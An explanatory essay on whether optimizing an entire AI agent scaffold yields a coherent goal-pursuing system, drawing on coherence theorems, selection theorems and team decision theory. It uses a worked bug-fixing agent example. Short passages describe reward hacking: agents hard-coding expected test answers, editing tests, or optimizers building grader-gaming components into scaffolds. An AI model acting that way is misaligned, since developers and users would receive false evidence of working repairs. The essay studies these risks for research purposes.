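# Does optimizing a whole AI agent scaffold make it pursue goals coherently?

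## Agent scaffolds, and what it means to optimize one as a whole

An AI agent is a computer system that works through a task in many steps using a language model, a program trained to continue text. The model itself only takes in text and returns text, so it cannot open a file or run a command, and it carries nothing over from one request to the next. The scaffold, which many papers call a "harness", is the ordinary software around the model that makes up for these limits. It writes the prompts (the text that goes into the model), runs the tools that the model's replies call for, stores notes, and sets the order of the steps (control flow). In a survey of such systems, Lin, Sheng and colleagues (2024) define the scaffold as the code that manages control flow, maintains state and executes tools in response to the model's output.

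Tests of agents measure the model and scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. We call the combination of model, prompts, tools, memory and control flow the composite system. The scaffold can greatly affect how well this system performs. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) cites a sixfold gap on a single benchmark between scaffolds around the same model. Engineers still build most scaffolds by hand, but researchers now have several automatic procedures that repeatedly revise a composite system to raise its score. It is an open question whether these procedures also make the system pursue goals coherently.

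### A bug-fixing agent

Suppose a customer reports that a company's invoicing software lists the invoice of 10 January before the one of 2 January. The program compares the dates as text, and "1" comes before "2". The agent's task is to correct the code without breaking anything else.

The scaffold starts with one call to the model, meaning one request and its reply. The prompt contains the customer's report, a list of the program's files and an instruction to write a plan. The planner might reply with a plan to reproduce the fault, find the code that compares dates, correct it and run the tests. The scaffold saves the plan in a memory file.

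The executor then does the work in an agent loop. The scaffold sends the model the plan and a list of tools for searching files, editing them and running commands. If the reply contains a tool request, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the output to the text so far and calls the model again. A stopping rule ends the loop when a reply contains no tool request or the number of calls reaches a limit, say forty. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, where one user instruction can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The text grows with every pass, and a model can accept only a limited amount at once, so Codex replaces the history with a shorter version when its length passes a threshold. The bug-fixing agent uses its memory file for this purpose, and the scaffold has rules for what to record there before it drops old output.

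The reviewer is another model call, whose prompt contains the report, the changed lines, the test results and an instruction to approve the repair or raise objections. The scaffold writes any objections to the memory file and sends them back to the executor, at most twice. It then submits the repair and empties the memory file. The planner, executor and reviewer can all use the same model, in which case they differ only in their prompts and available tools.

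Real systems come close to this. Anthropic has built a coding system from a planner, a generator and an evaluator, and it uses files to carry information between sessions. Lin and colleagues contrast two designs for repairing bugs. In Agentless, the model follows fixed steps. It names suspicious files, picks passages in them and then produces several candidate repairs. OpenHands gives the model a terminal and lets it choose its own steps. The invoicing example mixes the two designs, since its roles run in a fixed order but the executor chooses its own steps.

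Software tasks are convenient for experiments because a program can grade them. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of real bug reports from Python projects, counts a repair as successful only if the tests that used to fail now pass and the others still pass. *FrogNano* (2026), which trains a small coding model, describes an extra precaution in which the grader discards the agent's changes to the relevant test files and runs hidden tests instead.

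### The inner loop and the outer optimizer

A rollout is one complete run of the system on one task, from the customer's report to the finished repair. Everything described so far happens inside a rollout, in what researchers call the inner loop. The outer optimizer is the procedure that changes the composite system between rollouts to raise its score. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, divide the optimizer's work into four stages: diagnose failures from the records of past rollouts, propose edits, check the edited system on further tasks, and deploy it.

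When the executor reads a failed test and tries a different correction, that is the inner loop. When an optimizer goes through the logs of fifty repairs, finds that the executor often stops before running the tests, and adds a check to the scaffold, that is the outer one. The two have different aims, as Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, explain: an agent loop serves success on the task at hand, while for a loop that learns across tasks any single success or failure is secondary. (Some systems keep their memory from task to task, and their behaviour can then drift without any outer optimizer. The bug-fixing agent empties its file, which keeps the two loops apart.)

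The score is the number that the outer optimizer tries to raise. For Lee and colleagues, the aim of scaffold optimization is to find the scaffold $H$ with the highest expected score $S(H)$. Written out as a sum, that score is

$$S(H) = \sum_{x} p(x) \sum_{\tau} p(\tau \mid x, H, M)\; r(\tau, x)$$

where $M$ is the model, $x$ a task, $p(x)$ the probability that this task comes up, $\tau$ a rollout, $p(\tau \mid x, H, M)$ the probability that the scaffold and model produce that rollout on the task, and $r(\tau,x)$ the score of the rollout. In words: average the score over tasks and over repeated runs, and pick the scaffold with the highest average. If $r$ is 1 when the hidden tests pass and 0 when they fail, the average is the share of bugs repaired. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, state the same aim with the prompts and the model's weights as the things to choose. Weights are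 the numbers, set in training, that determine what a model replies.

Three kinds of outer optimizer dominate the research, and they differ in what they may touch.

| Part | In the bug-fixing agent | Prompt optimizer | Design search | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Instructions for planner, executor and reviewer | changes | can change | fixed |
| Examples | A sample bug report with a good plan | changes | can change | fixed |
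| Tools | File search, editor, command line | fixed | can change | fixed |
| Memory rules | What goes into the memory file, and when | fixed | can change | fixed |
| Control flow | Order of calls, two rounds of objections, limit of forty calls | fixed | can change | fixed |
| Model weights | The model behind all three roles | fixed | fixed | changes |

GEPA is a prompt optimizer. It runs the system on a small batch of tasks, gives a language model the record of the run and the grader's comments, and has that model rewrite the instructions for one module. If the batch score goes up, the new version joins the pool of candidates. Over many rewrites, a planner's one-line instruction can grow into a page of advice. Meta-Harness is a design search in which a coding agent writes new scaffold programs, typically about sixty in a run, with access to the code, scores and logs of every earlier candidate.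 Such a search could drop the reviewer or call it before the executor starts.

Reinforcement learning (RL) changes the model's weights. In *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs*, Ziems, Soylu and colleagues (2025) run a multi-call program several times on the same input, then adjust the weights to make the replies from better-scoring runs more likely. In their experiments, all the trainable calls share one set of adjustable weights. If the bug-fixing agent were trained this way, changing the planner would also change the reviewer, whereas a prompt optimizer can rewrite the planner's instructions without changing the reviewer's.

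Some work combines the cases that the table puts in separate columns. Ziems and colleagues also optimize prompts first and then weights, while *WHALE* (2026) and *HarnessX* (2026) optimize scaffold code and weights together.

"Optimizing the whole scaffold" can therefore mean scoring only the finished result of the composite system, with no separate scores for the planner or the reviewer, or it can mean letting the optimizer edit every part. GEPA meets the first condition but not the second, since it edits only prompts, usually one module's at a time. Any claim that selection acts on the system as a unit requires at least the first condition. How much the second adds is partly an empirical question.

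A score on the tasks that guided the optimizer is weak evidence by itself, so researchers also test the result on held-out tasks, which the optimizer never uses. *HarnessFlow* (2026), for instance, picks the scaffold with the best score on one set of tasks and reports its score on a separate set. Held-out tasks can still be very similar to the others. In its coding experiments, *Turbo Harness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) holds out individual bug reports but draws them from the same software projects as the training reports. A good result there shows that the system can handle new bugs in familiar projects, but not that it can handle an unfamiliar project.

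The optimizer also has to do credit assignment, which means working out which call or component deserves the credit or blame for a final result. If the invoicing repair fails, the executor may have written bad code, the planner may have pointed it to the wrong file, or a memory rule may have discarded the relevant error message. GEPA leaves the judgement to a language model that reads the record. Ziems and colleagues, in the main version of their method, give every call in a rollout that rollout's final score and compare each call with the corresponding calls in other rollouts. Credit assignment gets harder as a result passes through more roles and messages. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) adds that some of the credit belongs to decisions about whether to bring in another agent.

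Reward hacking means raising the score without accomplishing what the score was meant to measure. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) gives two standard examples from coding, in which the agent hard-codes the answers that the visible tests expect or changes the tests. The executor could do either during a single rollout. The outer optimizer can also build a hack into the scaffold, where it affects every later rollout. *HarnessX* lists forms this can take, including benchmark answers embedded in a prompt and a component that rewrites the agent's output into whatever the grader accepts.

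### Three possible outcomes

A system is coherent if it chooses as though it had one consistent set of preferences, so that no available policy does better by those preferences in every case. Coherence arguments hold that selection pressure pushes systems toward coherence. Goal pursuit, which is easier to see, means steering toward an outcome by different means as circumstances change, including circumstances that never came up during optimization. Calling a system an "agent" does not establish that it has either property. LessWrong's *AI "Agent" Scaffolds* remarks that scaffolded systems do not obviously have goals of their own.

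A higher score doesn't imply either of these, because the formula above has no term for how a system gets its results. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes a similar point about trained models: a model that wants reward, a model with a bundle of context-dependent habits and a model with some almost arbitrary long-term goal can all behave in ways that training favours. A higher average score also doesn't show that a system can solve many new cases. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) optimized a scaffold for several classification tasks, including predicting criminal charges from case descriptions. On that task, success on a single attempt rose by 25 percentage points, but when each system had 64 attempts per case, the share of cases solved at least once rose by only 3 points. The optimized system kept 49 of the 53 cases that the original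 could solve, lost 4 and added 7. Most of the improvement came from more reliably solving cases that the system could already solve, which is compatible with all three of the outcomes below.

One possibility is that the composite system pursues a single goal, even on new tasks. If the bug-fixing agent is given a project without tests, it should then find another way to check the order of the dates, perhaps with a short script that uses three invoices. If it loses file search, it should look through the folders. Its parts should also make the same trade-offs. If the reviewer rejects quick repairs that endanger other features, the planner should not keep proposing them, and rewording the bug report should not reverse the preference. The goal need not be the one the engineers intended. Reward hacking alone is not evidence of incoherence, because a system that found new ways to pass tests without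 repairing anything, in unfamiliar projects and under unfamiliar graders, would be pursuing one goal quite consistently.

The system may instead gather rules fitted to the scored tasks. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* calls a similar result in trained models a "kludge", meaning a tailored set of stand-ins for whatever training selects. If the scaffold works this way, its gains should shrink as tasks become less like the ones the optimizer worked on, and deleting a rule should hurt performance mainly on the few tasks it came from. A person reading the scaffold may also find the rules. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), a prompt that GEPA optimized for command-line tasks grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195, and the additions were named lessons from particular tasks.

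Some rules, such as "run the tests before finishing", help in nearly every project, so a system with a dozen of them could do well on held-out bugs without pursuing any goal. Even high performance on ordinary held-out tasks is therefore weak evidence of goal pursuit. To distinguish goal pursuit from rule-following, an experimenter needs situations where the rule is bad advice. In the project without tests, a rule-bound executor would call the missing test command until it ran out of attempts, or skip the check.

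The remaining possibility is that the parts stay separately tuned and work against each other. Changes that help individually should then hurt when combined, and restoring the untuned version of a component should sometimes raise the score. Shah and Kathrotia list patches that "pass alone but fail together" as a warning sign. In their example, a new filter shortens tool output and removes the error trace that a new check has to read. In the bug-fixing agent, an optimizer might tune the planner toward short plans, which save calls, and the reviewer toward demanding evidence for every step. The executor would then use up both rounds of objections on work that no plan had mentioned. If a conflict like this recurs across tasks, it is evidence against one consistent set of preferences. A crash because two components expect different file formats is an ordinary software fault and is much weaker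 evidence.

These outcomes can occur in the same system. An agent might adapt to different Python projects but fall back on memorized advice in other programming languages, while its reviewer obstructs it in both cases.

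## What coherence arguments assume about selection

Coherence arguments are the main theoretical reason to expect that optimization would give a composite system a single goal. They claim that a system that chooses inconsistently loses something it could have kept, and that any pressure against such losses will also act against the inconsistency. There is a good deal of mathematics on the first claim but much less on the second, which is the one that matters for an outer optimizer.

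### Money pumps and consistent prices

The standard illustration is the money pump. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, imagines a person who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The person is about to receive a slice of mushroom and pays a penny to switch to pineapple. They then accept two free swaps, from pineapple to onion and from onion to mushroom, and end up with the original slice and one penny less. If every swap cost a penny, a full circle would cost three pennies, and nothing in these preferences would prevent a second circle.

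Going round the circle is a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy does strictly better. Here the person could have kept the mushroom slice and the penny. The argument doesn't show which topping is best, because any of the six strict orderings of the three toppings would prevent the loss.

Another of Yudkowsky's examples is closer to a scaffold, because it involves one budget and many separate decisions. A hospital administrator has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. A $100,000 dialysis machine would save three lives, a $1 million liver transplant would save one, and there are many other options. Unless the administrator's choices fit some consistent price per life, moving the same money around would save more people. Yudkowsky makes an exception for options too large for the remaining budget. The choices can fit such a price even if the administrator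 has none in mind.

The bug-fixing agent has a budget of model calls. Suppose the executor spends its last ten calls tidying the code, which raises the chance of a successful repair by 1 percentage point, leaving none for a ten-call review that would raise it by 4. Moving those calls to the review would give a net gain of 3 points without using any more calls. Each role may look reasonable on its own, because the fault only shows when we compare how much the same number of calls helps in each role.

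### What the expected utility theorem proves

Most real choices also involve uncertainty, which is the subject of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected utility theorem. It deals with preferences over lotteries, meaning sets of outcomes with a probability attached to each. The theorem has four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent likes at least one at least as much as the other.
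- Transitivity: an agent that likes $X$ at least as much as $Y$, and $Y$ at least as much as $Z$, likes $X$ at least as much as $Z$.
- Independence: an agent that prefers $X$ to $Y$ also prefers a chance $p$ of $X$, and otherwise $Z$, to the same chance of $Y$, and otherwise $Z$.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers $X$ to $Y$ and $Y$ to $Z$, some mixture of $X$ and $Z$ is better than $Y$ and some other mixture is worse.

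An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$, which gives each outcome a number, such that

$$X \succeq Y \iff \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i) \;\ge\; \sum_i q_i\,u(x_i)$$

where $X \succeq Y$ means that the agent likes $X$ at least as much as $Y$, and $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities of outcome $x_i$ under $X$ and $Y$. Doubling every utility, or adding a million to each, leaves every choice the same.

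Independence is probably the least obvious of the axioms. Yudkowsky supports it with a version of the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain \$1 million to a 90% chance of \$5 million, but they also prefer a 45% chance of \$5 million to a 50% chance of \$1 million. Let $u(x)$ be the utility of getting $x$ million dollars, with $u(0) = 0$. The first preference requires $u(1) > 0.9\,u(5)$, and the second requires $0.45\,u(5) > 0.5\,u(1)$. Doubling the second inequality gives $0.9\,u(5) > u(1)$, which contradicts the first.

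Yudkowsky turns this into a money pump by adding a switch that selects either the \$1 million or the gamble on \$5 million, and a coin flip that decides whether the person gets to play. Before the flip, the person has a 50% chance of \$1 million or a 45% chance of \$5 million, depending on the switch, and pays a penny to move it to the gamble. If the coin then allows play, the choice is between a certain \$1 million and a 90% chance of \$5 million, and the person pays another penny to move the switch back.

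The theorem itself shows, without any switch, fee or trader, that a set of axioms and a formula describe the same preferences. It leaves open whether any real system satisfies the axioms, what would make a system come to satisfy them, and which outcomes the system would rank highly. Yudkowsky acknowledges this. In a footnote, he describes the essay's demonstrations as intuitive arguments that coherence theorems ought to exist, and he refers readers to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem for the real mathematics.

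### Does every behaviour count as coherent?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that coherence in this sense is too easy to achieve. As Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, sets out the objection, any behaviour at all maximizes some utility function. Take a policy $\pi$, a rule that gives an action for every possible history $h$, and define

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(h) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

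Any policy maximizes a utility function that gives the highest possible utility to whatever the policy does at each step. A creature that twitches on the ground maximizes such a function, and so does a bug-fixing agent that calls a missing test command forty times. If coherence excludes no behaviour, a system's coherence doesn't show whether it pursues goals.

The construction works only because it attaches utility to the system's own moves. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, attach it to final results instead. In their setting each action leads with certainty to a next state, only the state at a final time $T$ has value, and earlier steps earn nothing. The best value that a policy can still reach from state $s$ at time $t$ is

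$$V_t(s) = \max_{s' \text{ reachable from } s} V_{t+1}(s')$$

and an optimal policy always moves to a state with the highest $V$. Now take a policy that never moves, although it could go from any state to any other. Staying in state 1 is optimal only if state 1 is worth at least as much as state 2, and staying in state 2 is optimal only if the reverse holds. The same goes for every pair, so all final states must have equal value. The policy is optimal only if it makes no difference how things end. If earlier steps could earn rewards, the result would disappear, because the rewards could pay for whatever the policy does, as they do in Shah's construction.

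This version suits scaffolds quite well. The theorem needs no adversary who offers bad trades, and a grader that runs hidden tests checks only the finished repair, not the steps the agent took. The theorem also covers nearly optimal policies, which can be inconsistent only between final states of nearly equal value. A high score therefore doesn't rule out these small inconsistencies. The main weakness is the assumption that the policy always knows exactly what state it is in. Wentworth and Lorell say the proof fails if the policy is uncertain about its current state, and a bug-fixing agent knows only the files it has opened.

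Grace answers Shah differently, arguing that a consideration that rules out no behaviour can still make some behaviours much more likely than others. Whether a system is coherent also depends on the preferences that actually produce its behaviour, and those don't change because an observer can invent a utility function that makes the behaviour look coherent. In Grace's example, an assistant offers to buy a gym membership for \$5 a week, upgrades to \$7 for added morning classes, and then accepts evening-only use for \$1 off. Some utility function ranks exactly that sequence first. But if the assistant favours good memberships and saving money, it is now paying an extra dollar a week for morning classes its user can't attend, and it has a reason to change.

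Grace names three ways a reason to be consistent could make agents more consistent. The agent may reform itself, the process that creates it may favour consistent versions, or consistent agents may outcompete inconsistent ones. The second includes "selection procedures directed at success", a fair description of an outer optimizer. However, Grace works through only self-reform, and expects the other two to be similar but says they have received less thought.

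The essay also argues that coherence tends to lead to goal pursuit, because inconsistent strategies waste effort. For example, a company that cycles through three chief executives with different priorities spends much of its energy undoing its own policies. Grace doesn't know how strong this force is, and notes that humans still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* adds that the force applies only to things whose choices might thwart their own preferences.

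A planner and a reviewer with fixed prompts may have no such preferences, but Grace suggests that their makers do. If you would refuse to pay \$13 for a red ball and your AI pays \$15 for one because it is Tuesday, you have a reason to change the AI even if it has no reason to change itself. This seems the more plausible source of pressure toward coherence in composite systems, and it means the pressure depends on what the makers measure.

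### Preferences with gaps

Coherence arguments usually start from a supposed theorem that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies if it can't be represented as maximizing expected utility. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) reviewed the results cited for this claim and found that none of them establishes it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which construct sets of bets that guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated policies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

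Thornley mainly disputes completeness. A person may be unable to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still be unable to choose when someone adds a dollar to the egg. A person who was indifferent between the two would then take the egg. Thornley calls the first person's attitude a preferential gap, and no utility function can represent it.

A money pump is possible here too. The person starts with the egg and the dollar, swaps them for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against a preference, but together they lose the person a dollar. Thornley proposes a rule against choosing any option that is worse than one already turned down. Under this rule, the person keeps the album after giving up the egg and the dollar. The rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it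 knows in advance which trades it will face, and it can reason backwards from the later ones.

Applying the rule in a scaffold would also require a record of the options the system has turned down. Suppose the bug-fixing agent replaces repair A with repair B, deletes A from its memory file, and later adopts a slightly worse version of A. The reviewer would have no way to notice that the agent had ended up with something worse than A. So whether gaps in a system's preferences lead to losses can depend on its memory rules.

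A critic answered Thornley in the comments with a small theorem. Suppose an agent would pay to move from world 1 to world 2, and from world 2 to world 3. If nobody can extract money from the agent by leading it in a circle, it must demand payment to move from world 3 back to world 1. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that it rules out only cyclic preferences, and an agent without them can still have gaps in its preferences. *Let’s look for coherence theorems* later made the disputed general claim precise and proved it false.

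Gaps in preferences arise naturally when several parts of a composite system share control. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes a committee that must agree unanimously to any change. One member prefers pepperoni pizza and the other prefers mushroom, so the committee keeps whichever it already has. No series of trades can drain its money, but no utility function over toppings describes its choices. Wentworth argues that any cycle-free preferences over a finite set of options match some committee of this kind. An executor and a reviewer who can veto its work look rather like such a committee. If Wentworth is right, selection against waste could leave a composite system as a committee indefinitely.

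Four years later, Wentworth changed his mind. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that committees also miss out on gains. They give two people, John and David, the following utilities for three toppings:

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| David | 1 | 3 | 2 |

John and David receive random offers to change their pizza topping, and either can veto a change. John blocks any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks any move from anchovy to pepperoni, yet both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Before any offers arrive, they can sign a contract under which each gives up his veto with a set probability. With the right probabilities, they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before, mushroom less often and pepperoni more often, so both gain on average. Wentworth and Lorell argue that such contracts remain worthwhile until a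 committee like this one behaves like a single utility maximizer.

John and David can foresee the benefit and negotiate, which a planner prompt and a reviewer prompt can't do. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer, evolution or a training procedure could adjust the preferences beforehand instead. An outer optimizer could plausibly play that role. But their argument is a sketch, and they list several difficulties. For example, the members may disagree about which offers are likely, and the contract may have to change as new information arrives.

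### Five conditions for selection

Wentworth (2021), in *Selection Theorems*, proposed a research programme on this missing link, seeking theorems that would show what kinds of agent natural selection, machine learning or a market tends to produce across a broad class of environments. *Understanding Selection Theorems* (2022) also counts as selection an AI researcher's scrapping some agent designs and keeping others, which is roughly what a design search automates. Wentworth includes the coherence theorems in the programme but acknowledges that they don't deal with selection directly. The theorems show that a better strategy exists, and one would then expect selection to favour it, "all else equal".

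For a composite system, that qualification hides at least five conditions:

1. One score covers the whole system. This comes from the coherence literature, where the hospital example has a single count of lives and the toy theorem a single value for each final state. With separate scores, the planner and the reviewer could both do very well while the repairs failed.

2. The parts can change together. The pizza contract is the source of this one. If John alone gives up his veto, he ends up with more anchovy and gets nothing in return. Applying the point to prompts and code is an inference, and separate tuning may sometimes be enough, depending on how the parts interact.

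3. Inconsistency costs something that the score registers. Every money pump involves a loss, but the loss counts by the agent's own preferences. An outer optimizer responds only to a loss of score. If calls are free and the score is the share of bugs repaired, an executor that goes in circles for twenty calls and then fixes the bug gets full marks.

4. The optimizer runs enough trials to detect the cost. None of the works above states this condition. It follows from the fact that optimizers estimate scores from a limited number of noisy rollouts.

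5. The tasks vary enough that pursuing a goal beats following a list of rules. Wentworth's "broad class of environments" points in this direction, but how much variety a scaffold would need is again a matter of inference.

Even all five together would not guarantee coherence, because the optimizer can keep a more consistent version of the system only if it happens to propose one.

### How many trials it takes

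Suppose a conflict between the planner and the reviewer lowers the bug-fixing agent's success rate from 80% to 74%. That is a substantial loss, and a developer who knew about it would certainly want to fix it. The optimizer tests a consistent version and an inconsistent version on 50 tasks each, drawn independently. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far it typically strays from the true value by chance, is

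$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{50} + \frac{0.74 \times 0.26}{50}} \approx 0.084$$

or 8.4 percentage points. The noise is larger than the 6-point effect. For the effect to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, the standard error has to fall to 3 points:

$$n = \frac{0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.74 \times 0.26}{0.03^2} \approx 392 \text{ tasks per version.}$$

Even then, the measured difference would fall short of the threshold about half the time. For an 80% chance of passing it, each version needs about 790 tasks.

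Testing both versions on the same tasks helps, because some bugs are easy or hard for both. Suppose 10% of the tasks are solved only by the consistent version, 4% are solved only by the inconsistent one, and both get the same result on the rest. The variance of the difference per task is then $0.14 - 0.06^2 = 0.1364$, and about 152 tasks are enough for the average difference of 0.06 to reach two standard errors.

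An optimizer can choose between two versions without a statistically significant difference. If it keeps whichever scores higher on 50 independent tasks each, it will keep the consistent version about 72% of the time and the inconsistent one about 20%, with ties making up the rest. This selection pressure would add up if the same conflict were tested many times, but that may not happen, because each candidate in a design search can change several things at once. Luck also has a large effect on the top score when there are many candidates. If sixty candidates all had a true success rate of 74% and each ran on 50 tasks, the highest score would average about 88%. That gap is more than twice as large as the real benefit of removing the conflict.

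The variety of the tasks also affects these numbers. Suppose one system pursues the goal of a correct repair and another follows rules fitted to familiar obstacles. Both solve 80% of tasks with familiar obstacles, but on tasks with unfamiliar ones the first solves 80% and the second 40%. If 5% of the tasks contain an unfamiliar obstacle, the overall rates are 80% and 78%, and showing the difference at two standard errors takes about 3,300 independent tasks per version. If half of the tasks contain one, the rates are 80% and 60%, and 40 tasks per version are enough. A narrow set of tasks therefore gives goal pursuit only a small advantage that is very hard to detect.

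### Unified agents or bounded services

People who accept much of this theory still disagree about what competition will produce. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern argues, partly on economic grounds, that it favours agents over tools, which only give information and leave the actions to people. If a human overseer accounts for half of the delay in a trading system's decisions, improving the software can at most double the system's speed, so the overseer becomes an increasingly expensive bottleneck.

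The rest of Gwern's case concerns intelligence. An agent can always refrain from acting, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool if it has enough data to learn when action helps. Gwern counts many things as actions, including how much computation to spend on a question, which data to learn from and which network architecture to use. On this view, agency also helps in design search and training. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, similarly predicts that AIs in general tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective.

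Drexler (2019) observes in *Reframing Superintelligence* that studies of very advanced AI had usually pictured a mind inside a rational, utility-directed agent, an abstraction that began as an idealized model of human decision makers. Drexler starts instead from how developers produce AI systems and what those systems do, which is to provide services by performing tasks. He defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. The bug-fixing agent fits this definition well, since it is limited to forty calls and two rounds of objections, and it empties its memory file after every repair. An optimizer could raise the agent's score for years without giving it any aim beyond fixing the current bug.

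These expectations conflict less than they seem to. Gwern's argument is mainly about autonomy, and a system can work for hours without human help while its parts follow inconsistent rules. The claim that the best agent matches the best tool is about the best possible systems, and a search through sixty candidates may not come close to finding one. A bounded service can also pursue a single goal very consistently within its forty calls. The expectations conflict more over whether developers will keep the bounds. If scores keep rising as developers allow more calls and let memory carry over between tasks, competition will push them to loosen the limits that make the system a service, but they will have little reason to do so if the gains level off early.

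In early forum discussions of scaffolded language models, one commenter suggested that agency could come from a loop of planning, criticism, execution and review around the model, rather than from the model itself. Another thought developers would build such loops because agents are useful, but expected a system with a text predictor at its core to be easier to align than other kinds of advanced AI. The commenters had in mind loops that developers would write to make their products more useful, and did not consider a procedure that scores the whole loop and rewrites it hundreds of times.

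## When tuning the parts produces a coherent whole

Many outer optimizers edit one part of a composite system at a time and keep the edits that raise the score. This process may produce a system whose parts serve one goal as well as they can, or it may stop at a point where no single edit helps even though a much better combination exists. Economists and control theorists studied this problem long before anyone built agents from language models.

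### Teams with a single score

Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed the theory of teams from the 1950s on, in work that includes *Team Decision Problems* (1955). A team is a group of decision-makers who have different information but a common goal. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (Yüksel and Saldi, 2016) presents a general model by the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen in which each action belongs to a separate decision-maker who acts only once. Even a person with a perfect memory counts as a new member of the team each time they act. This model fits a composite system well, since each model call has only the information that the scaffold puts in its prompt.

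Let $\gamma_i$ be the rule that turns member $i$'s information into an action, and let $S(\gamma_1,\dots,\gamma_N)$ be the expected score of the whole team. (Control theorists usually minimize a cost, which is the same problem with the sign reversed.) The rules are team-optimal if no other set of rules scores higher. They are person-by-person optimal if no member can raise the score alone, so that for every member $i$ and every alternative rule $\beta$

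$$S(\gamma_1^*,\dots,\gamma_N^*) \;\ge\; S(\gamma_1^*,\dots,\gamma_{i-1}^*,\,\beta,\,\gamma_{i+1}^*,\dots,\gamma_N^*)$$

In game theory, this condition is a Nash equilibrium among players who all receive the same payoff. Every team-optimal set of rules meets it, but so do some much worse sets.

Suppose the planner in the bug-fixing agent can point to the faulty code in two ways. Under convention X it gives line numbers, and under convention Y it gives the names of functions. The executor's prompt tells it which to expect. Line numbers shift whenever the executor adds a line, so Y works better when both parts use it, but a mismatch usually sends the executor to the wrong place. Imagine these success rates:

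| | Executor uses X | Executor uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| Planner uses X | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Planner uses Y | 0.2 | 0.9 |

If the planner and the executor both start with X, the system repairs 60% of bugs. If an optimizer rewrites only one of their prompts for Y, the rate drops to 20% and the optimizer discards the change. More rollouts won't help, because they only confirm that each single edit does harm. The system stays at 60% until the optimizer changes both prompts at once, which raises the rate to 90%.

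Adjusting both parts together is still not enough if the adjustments are small. Let the planner use Y with probability $p$ and the executor with probability $q$, independently. The success rate is

$$S(p,q) = 0.6 - 0.4p - 0.4q + 1.1pq$$

When $p$ and $q$ are both near zero, a small increase in either lowers the score. Raising both by equal amounts also lowers it, to about 45% when each is 0.36, and the score doesn't return to 60% until each is about 0.73. Reinforcement learning that starts near X and follows the slope of the score would push both parts back toward X, even though it can adjust both. So the condition from the pizza contract, that the parts can change together, sometimes has to mean that several parts can change by a large amount at once.

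When the system is stuck at X, the planner and executor follow the same convention and don't work against each other. Replacing just one of them with a version that uses Y would lower the score. But the system still misses repairs that the same model and tools could make.

An optimizer may still move the whole system to Y. It might propose an executor prompt that accepts either convention. The score stays at 60%, but the planner can then switch to Y without a mismatch. A search that keeps only edits that raise the score would usually reject that first edit. Noise in the scores can also help. If the optimizer compares versions on three independent tasks each, a mismatched system with a true success rate of 20% will beat the original about 6% of the time, and switching the other part then raises the rate to 90%. Testing on more tasks reduces the chance of accepting bad edits, but it also makes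 this route to Y less likely.

### Where separate tuning is enough

Radner found conditions under which a team can't get stuck in this way. The team has to be static, meaning that no member's action affects what another member knows. The actions have to be numbers or lists of numbers, and the cost has to be a convex and differentiable function of them. Convex means that the cost halfway between two sets of actions is never above the average of their two costs. Under these and some further technical conditions, any person-by-person optimum is also a team optimum. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) recounts that Krainak and colleagues later relaxed one of the technical conditions, which was too strict for some applications.

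Suppose the planner gets $a$ minutes of computing time and the executor gets $b$ minutes, and we want to minimize $(a+b-10)^2 + a^2 + b^2$. If both start at zero and we tune one at a time, $a$ moves to 5, then $b$ to 2.5, $a$ to 3.75, and $b$ to 3.125. Both eventually settle at 3⅓, the best possible pair. Some numerical settings of a scaffold, such as time limits, may behave roughly like this.

Prompts and code don't meet Radner's conditions, because two prompts can't be averaged and there is no slope between them. Choosing prompts at random lets us describe the choice with probabilities, like $p$ and $q$ above, but the score is then saddle-shaped, curving up in one direction and down in another. An agent loop is also a dynamic team, because the executor reads the planner's plan.

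Witsenhausen showed how to rewrite many dynamic teams as static ones, and Yüksel and Saldi note that this always works when the members' observations come from a countable set, such as the set of finite texts. But the rewriting moves the influence of earlier actions into the cost function, by multiplying it by factors for how likely each observation is, and the new cost function is not guaranteed to be convex.

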